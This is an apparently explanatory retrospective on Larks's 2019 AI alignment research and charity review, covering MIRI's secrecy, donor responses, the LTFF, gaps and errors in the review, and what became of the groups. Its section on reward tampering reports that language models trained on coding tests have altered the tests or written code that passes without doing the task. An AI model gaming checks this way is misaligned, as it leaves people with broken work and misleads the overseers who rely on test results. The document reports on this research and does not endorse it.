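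Another commenter offered a counterexample to his claim about outside checking, recalling that Open Philanthropy had evaluated MIRI's public work and made a substantial donation because it liked the logical induction paper. Pace agreed, and added that the same funder had thought MIRI's earlier work "pretty terrible". Publication had therefore given at least one sceptical funder grounds to change its mind, but ordinary donors could not evaluate the secret research in the same way.

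Pace also found it funny that Larks worried both that MIRI had no good research and that it was hiding the field's best work. But the two worries are compatible, since a donor who can't see the research can't rule out either. Pace himself thought the secrecy was bad for public debate and wanted MIRI to write up at least a few clear results. He also relied on its annual reports, and feared that without them he would be told years later that "we've increasingly realised this research is doomed".

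Vanessa Kosoy, who disclosed that MIRI funded her research, objected to Larks's inference. She thought it fair to judge an organisation only by its public output, but said a donor can do this even if some of the output is private. She compared secret research to management overhead. Donors would prefer to spend less on it, other things being equal, but she argued that an organisation with high overheads may still be the best one to fund.

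Her principle is sound, but it doesn't help MIRI's case much. MIRI spent about $6 million in 2019, and Larks summarised two publications led by its people, one of them by Kosoy herself. CHAI spent $2 million, and he summarised six. The comparison is crude, because papers differ in value and MIRI also released material that he did not summarise, but it supports his decision even if we don't suspect MIRI of abuse. MIRI's large budget, which he mentioned almost as an afterthought, was a better reason than its lack of disclosure.

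### How the secret research turned out

A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work. MIRI reported in a 2024 strategy update that it had supported the programme on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, then turned mainly to policy and public communication.

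The failure does not prove that Larks was right to withhold his money. Ambitious research often fails, and Larks had written, when discussing Ought, that donors should not hold negative results against an organisation. The failure also looks unlike the abuses he had described, because MIRI publicly said the work had gone badly, and a group that was hiding misconduct or deluding itself would probably not have done that.

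It does count against relying on the confidence of an organisation's leaders, as Pace had done. In *MIRI's 2019 Fundraiser* (2019), Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected but predicted exciting results "reasonably soon". Donors could not examine the work to judge that prediction themselves.

Larks had seen this report but gave it little weight, because he thought such self-assessments mostly reflect how optimistic an organisation is or how keen it is to sell itself. He was wrong to discount it, because an organisation asking for money has a strong incentive to sound successful, so its admission of disappointing progress deserves more attention than a boast would. Pace took the admission as a sign of candour, and the following year's news supports him on that point.

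We can learn less from the outcome about secrecy itself. When MIRI announced the policy, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, told Axios that it would at least generate data about the consequences (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018). But Soares did not list secrecy among the possible causes of the failure, and nobody knows whether outside criticism would have exposed the problems sooner.

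Small donors had little effect on the project. By its December 2020 update, MIRI had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else.

### The case for the Long-Term Future Fund

Larks had been sceptical of the LTFF because its previous manager already had access to far more money through Open Philanthropy, and made infrequent grants to large organisations that donors could evaluate for themselves. By 2019 the fund had four managers, all unpaid as far as Larks knew, and it supported a much wider range of projects. He was most excited by its grants for individual research, events and platforms, but generally doubted the value of paying people to improve their skills.

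The donation fits his view that new projects should be funded by people who know them well. An outsider who can't find or assess such projects can give the money to someone who can. For example, the LTFF had supported AI Safety Camp, and Larks had been unable to find out about the camp's finances.

Giving to the fund meant that Larks had to trust other people's judgement, which he had declined to do with MIRI. The difference was that Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, published long explanations of its grants, and Larks admired his openness. Larks disagreed with some of the grants but still thought the fund offered small donors something valuable.

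His main complaint was that over a quarter of the money went to major organisations. He argued that many individual donors could evaluate these themselves and gave to the LTFF to reach projects they couldn't evaluate. They would probably have to regard the grants to major organisations as a mild "tax". The largest intended recipient was the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops with MIRI for computer scientists interested in AI risk. The managers recommended $300,000 for it, just over a fifth of their total recommendations.

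The fund paid only half of that. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve every grant, had not yet approved the other $150,000 when a private donor stepped in and paid it. Habryka said the Centre was still deciding at the time and that he expected it would have agreed.

Larks also objected to the managers' resubmitting a grant, worth 1.3% of the year's total, that had drawn harsh criticism on the forum. He feared that some money might go to comfortable positions for members of the community instead of to the best projects. Habryka explained that logistical problems had delayed the Centre's evaluation until the next funding round, when it turned the grant down. The resubmission was therefore not a second endorsement. This answers the complaint about procedure, but it doesn't show that the managers should have recommended the grant in the first place.

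The "tax" is smaller than it sounds, because a donor loses only if the fund picks a large organisation that is worse than the one the donor would have chosen. Larks was also giving to established groups himself. He repeated the point about the tax in his 2020 edition, and one reader said they would not feel taxed as long as a meaningful share went to projects they would never have heard of.

### Did donors follow him?

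Larks asked readers to tell him if the review had informed their donations, but there is no total for the donations it influenced. It did reach people beyond the forum. Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, explained in his giving guide how to find and decode the review's conclusions. For readers who didn't want to do that, he linked to the donation page of what he called Larks's top recommended charity, although Larks had not named one. The guide also offered support for MIRI, which Larks had turned down. Alexander wrote that MIRI gave people little to evaluate, so a decision to donate would probably depend on whether they trusted it, and he did.

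MIRI's fundraiser that December brought in $601,120, well short of its $1 million goal and of the $947,000 it had raised in 2018. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists its non-disclosure policy among eight possible reasons for the shortfall. Several donors had said they disagreed with the policy or lacked the information to compare MIRI with other groups. The post adds that a "2019 alignment research review" prominently cited these concerns, a description that fits Larks's.

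This does not show that he caused the shortfall, and MIRI said it did not know how much each factor mattered. The other factors included changes to American tax law, fewer opportunities for matched donations, and doubts about how much more an organisation with a much larger budget could achieve. One to four large donors tend to determine the result each year, and in 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000. A fifth of the total arrived in a single minute on 3 December, more than two weeks before Larks published. The total had fallen most steeply the year before, from $2.5 million in 2017.

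The clearest evidence of Larks's influence comes from individual readers. The reader who did not mind the "tax" wrote that the 2020 edition had moved them further towards giving to the LTFF. Another used it to evaluate more organisations quickly when a donation-matching scheme opened.

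## How good a record of the field is it?

Readers valued the review as a reference work as well as a guide to giving. The moderator who curated it on LessWrong called it "one of the most comprehensive bibliographies for AI Alignment research", along with the spreadsheet behind the Alignment Newsletter. Rohin Shah, then at CHAI, ran the newsletter, which summarised new papers. The newsletter's writers later said the 2020 edition of Larks's review showed how much work they had missed.

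The 2019 bibliography has just over 100 entries. Shah surveyed roughly the same period and linked to more than 300 articles, out of perhaps 500 he found.

### One subject in two reviews

Shah published his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* in January 2020, about a month after Larks's review. He organised it by idea, gave no budgets, and left authors and organisations out of the text so that readers would judge arguments without relying on trust in whoever made them. Shah linked to Larks's review, and in 2020 Larks recommended Shah's to anyone who wanted to know what people had been working on rather than where to donate.

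The difference is clear in their treatment of how people could supervise an AI system more capable than themselves. In iterated amplification, the proposal behind Ought's experiments, a person hands the pieces of a hard question to copies of a model. This produces better answers but is slow, so researchers train a new model to give such answers directly, then repeat the process with that model. In debate, a model argues against a copy of itself in front of a human judge, in the hope that it is easier to expose a lie than to tell one.

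Larks gave these ideas a shared hashtag but covered the work in separate entries for Ought, OpenAI and AI Safety Camp. He reports that Ought's trees of sub-questions had grown very large, and that newcomers at the camp had extended an earlier test of debate on images of handwritten digits. These details help a donor, but they don't explain how the projects are related.

Shah said that both methods try to approximate the answer an enormous tree of people would reach if each handled one small piece of the question, so he expected either both to work or neither. Sceptics thought some problems require one mind to hold a lot of context, or to have an insight that nobody can break into steps. One reply was that people in the tree could use a rule of thumb simply because it works. Shah hoped for informative evidence within a year.

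Because the review was a yearly series, Larks could follow the idea in later editions and record some of that evidence. In 2020 he described an experiment in which Ought broke down judgements about film reviews into trees with only two layers below the root. He did not find the results encouraging. In 2021 he summarised work by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano on "obfuscated arguments", in which an honest debater knows the other side is wrong but can't locate the faulty step. They found that such arguments could arise quite commonly.

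Shah was often better on the limits of a method. Larks called Ryan Carey's paper on quantilization excellent. Shah pointed out that nobody can safely apply the technique repeatedly. Picking at random from the top 1/Q of a system's options can multiply its chance of disaster by as much as Q. With Q = 5 and an initial risk of at most 1%, three rounds give:

1% → 5% → 25% → 125%

A limit above 100% guarantees nothing.

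Larks covered more law, economics and philosophy than Shah did. Shah's pages on strategy dealt mostly with the speed of AI progress, forecasting and computing power. He reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Larks discussed computing power through Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods with a lot of computing power beat systems built on human expertise. He found the essay fairly persuasive but wondered if Sutton had cherry-picked his examples. Shah's account gave readers a better idea of what was driving the field.

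### Missing work

One important paper appears in neither Larks's summaries nor his bibliography. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (September 2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2 on people's judgements of its writing. People saw four samples and chose the best. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then used reinforcement learning to make GPT-2 write text that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour:

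adjusted reward = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) ÷ ρ(y|x))

Here r is the reward model's score for text y written in response to prompt x. The new model gives that text probability π, the original model gives it probability ρ, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make the model's writing more cheerful or more descriptive. Summarising was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Raters liked these summaries, but the researchers suspected that the raters were relying on simple rules of thumb. OpenAI later used the same basic method to train ChatGPT.

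Larks could have known about the paper, which came out more than two months before his cut-off, from a group he was reviewing. Christiano, whose other work he summarised, was one of its authors. But its importance for chatbots became clear only later. Shah gave the subject only one line in a list: "Learning preferences for natural language (rather than the standard RL setup)". In 2020, Larks summarised a follow-up in which OpenAI paid for more careful feedback and trained a model whose summaries people preferred, on average, to human-written ones.

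Interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network, is a larger gap. None of the nineteen hashtags covers it, and Larks summarised no paper that examined a network's inner workings. Shah said he hadn't kept up with the subject and suggested one paper to start with. Someone who read both reviews might have thought that hardly anybody worked on interpretability. By 2021 Larks had added a hashtag for it and applied it to at least six works. In one, which he called excellent, researchers at OpenAI worked out how part of an image-recognition network detects curves, then more or less rebuilt that part from their description.

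Commenters noticed other gaps. One said the review left out two posts that applied a theory of how the brain predicts its surroundings to AI safety. Another asked why CFAR had no entry of its own, given that Larks thought highly of the workshops it ran with MIRI.

### Errors and forecasts

Larks's mistaken definition of a mesa-optimizer is the error most likely to mislead. Readers who use the review as a reference should also correct some smaller ones:

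- CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, not "Human-Aligned AI".
- Will MacAskill alone wrote "A Critique of Functional Decision Theory". Larks listed Abram Demski as co-author because MacAskill had thanked him and he had commented at length.
- Larks credited Google Brain researchers with a post on careers in information security. A reader pointed out that its only listed authors were Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser.
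- Wei Dai's list of alignment problems for philosophers appears twice, with two different summaries.
- The introduction promises to compare reserves with 2019 budgets, but the calculations use 2020 budgets.

Readers can also use the 2020 edition to check the runway figures, which were based on each group's planned spending. The last column below divides each group's same reserves by its reported 2020 spending.

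| Group | Planned 2020 budget | Reported 2020 spending | Runway in the review (years) | Runway at reported spending (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $6,800,000 | $7,500,000 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| CHAI | $2,150,000 | $1,650,000 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Effective Altruism Foundation | $995,000 | $1,100,000 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Ought | $2,500,000 | $1,200,000 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| GCRI | $250,000 | $300,000 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

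The review's runway figure was badly off for a group that planned to grow quickly. Ought goes from the shortest runway of the five to the second longest. It hired more slowly than planned and stopped its experiments with human participants. The pandemic cut CHAI's spending, while MIRI paid for places outside Berkeley where its staff could live and work together.

### What became of the groups

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. Larks had seen signs of trouble in 2021, when he reported that Oxford had banned it from fundraising. He didn't know why, and said the lack of disclosure made the institute very hard to assess. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, closed in 2025.

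CHAI and CSET became much richer. In the 2021 edition, Larks listed new Open Philanthropy grants of $12 million to CHAI and $47 million to CSET. CHAI then had about $11 million in cash and pledges, enough to cover 6.2 years of its planned budget. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

GCRI remained small, but its output recovered. Larks summarised three of its publications in 2019, four in 2020 and six in 2021, although one of the six was a short statement on the attack on the US Capitol. In 2020 he quoted Riedel and Deibel's count of citations over the previous five years. GCRI came second for non-technical work on AI safety, which is impressive for a group that spent $300,000 a year, though it was well behind FHI.

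Ought gave up its original experiments and began building Elicit, a research assistant based on GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2. Elicit became a separate company in 2023. OpenAI lost most of its safety team around December 2020. Several of those who left founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals, and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center. Larks wrote that the reasons they gave for leaving did not fully make sense to him.

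Many of the best-known safety groups did not exist when Larks wrote the 2019 edition. Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research were founded in 2021. Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute were founded in 2023. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, split from the Alignment Research Center the same year. Funders changed quickly too. In 2021 Larks expected large and thoughtful grants from the new FTX Foundation, but the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in 2022.

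### Was he right about policy and GPT-2?

Larks thought that campaigns for regulation would antagonise AI researchers, and that no useful policy would pass until the leading ones agreed. Regulation did provoke a backlash. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. AI companies and some prominent researchers opposed the bill, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, supported it. The governor vetoed it. A year later, although researchers still had not reached a consensus, he signed SB 53, a narrower law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

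Larks was also too pessimistic about Europe. In 2021 he noted that the European Union's proposed AI Act exempted general-purpose systems unless someone used them for a high-risk purpose. He doubted that lawmakers would fix this later, because the EU often leaves flawed rules unamended. But they added rules for general-purpose models before passing the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. The campaigns did not prevent legislation, and some of the researchers he expected them to alienate joined them, though Larks could still argue that none of these laws is useful.

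His doubts about GPT-2 hold up better. When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Larks was right about the model, although the risk of direct harm was only part of the reason for the delay. In 2021 he acknowledged that OpenAI had also delayed the release "to normalise doing so for future technologies". Many critics of the delay had pointed to computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after a pause. In 2020 Larks summarised a paper by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe that questioned whether this practice suits AI, and he thought it important to answer those critics.

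### Reward tampering after 2019

The 2019 work on reward tampering examined when an agent would have a reason to interfere with its own reward. Larks returned to the problem in 2020, covering a DeepMind proposal in which the agent asks a person to judge actions other than the one it is taking, so it gains nothing by corrupting the answer. Larks noted that this removes the incentive to tamper but doesn't strongly discourage it. The evidence still came from toy models.

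The problem has since appeared in large language models. Developers often train them to program by rewarding code that passes automated tests. Some models have learned to alter the tests, or to write code that passes without doing what the task requires.

Altering a test is close to the tampering that Everitt and colleagues had analysed, because it changes how the reward is calculated. Code that merely passes a weak test exploits a flaw in the reward without changing it. In both cases, training has rewarded a real model for passing tests instead of doing what people wanted.

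### The later editions and their successors

Larks published two more editions. For 2020 he began asking organisations whether anyone significant had joined or left, and found them much keener to mention arrivals than departures. He also added the citation rankings. For 2021 he asked each organisation which other group it would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund was the clear favourite, and Larks gave his own money to it that year.

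The 2021 edition was less independent because Larks had acquired many conflicts of interest. He couldn't disclose some of them, and told readers to assume that he might have one with any group he reviewed. This matters more for his verdicts than for his list of papers. He also said he was spending more time collecting scattered information and less time analysing it. He advertised for a research assistant to help with the next edition, but no 2022 edition appeared.

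The nearest successors are the "Shallow review" posts, which began in November 2023 with "Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety" and continued in 2024 and 2025. They organise the field by line of research, as Shah does, and list the people involved, recent results, criticisms and known funders. They don't compare charities' budgets and reserves or recommend where to give.
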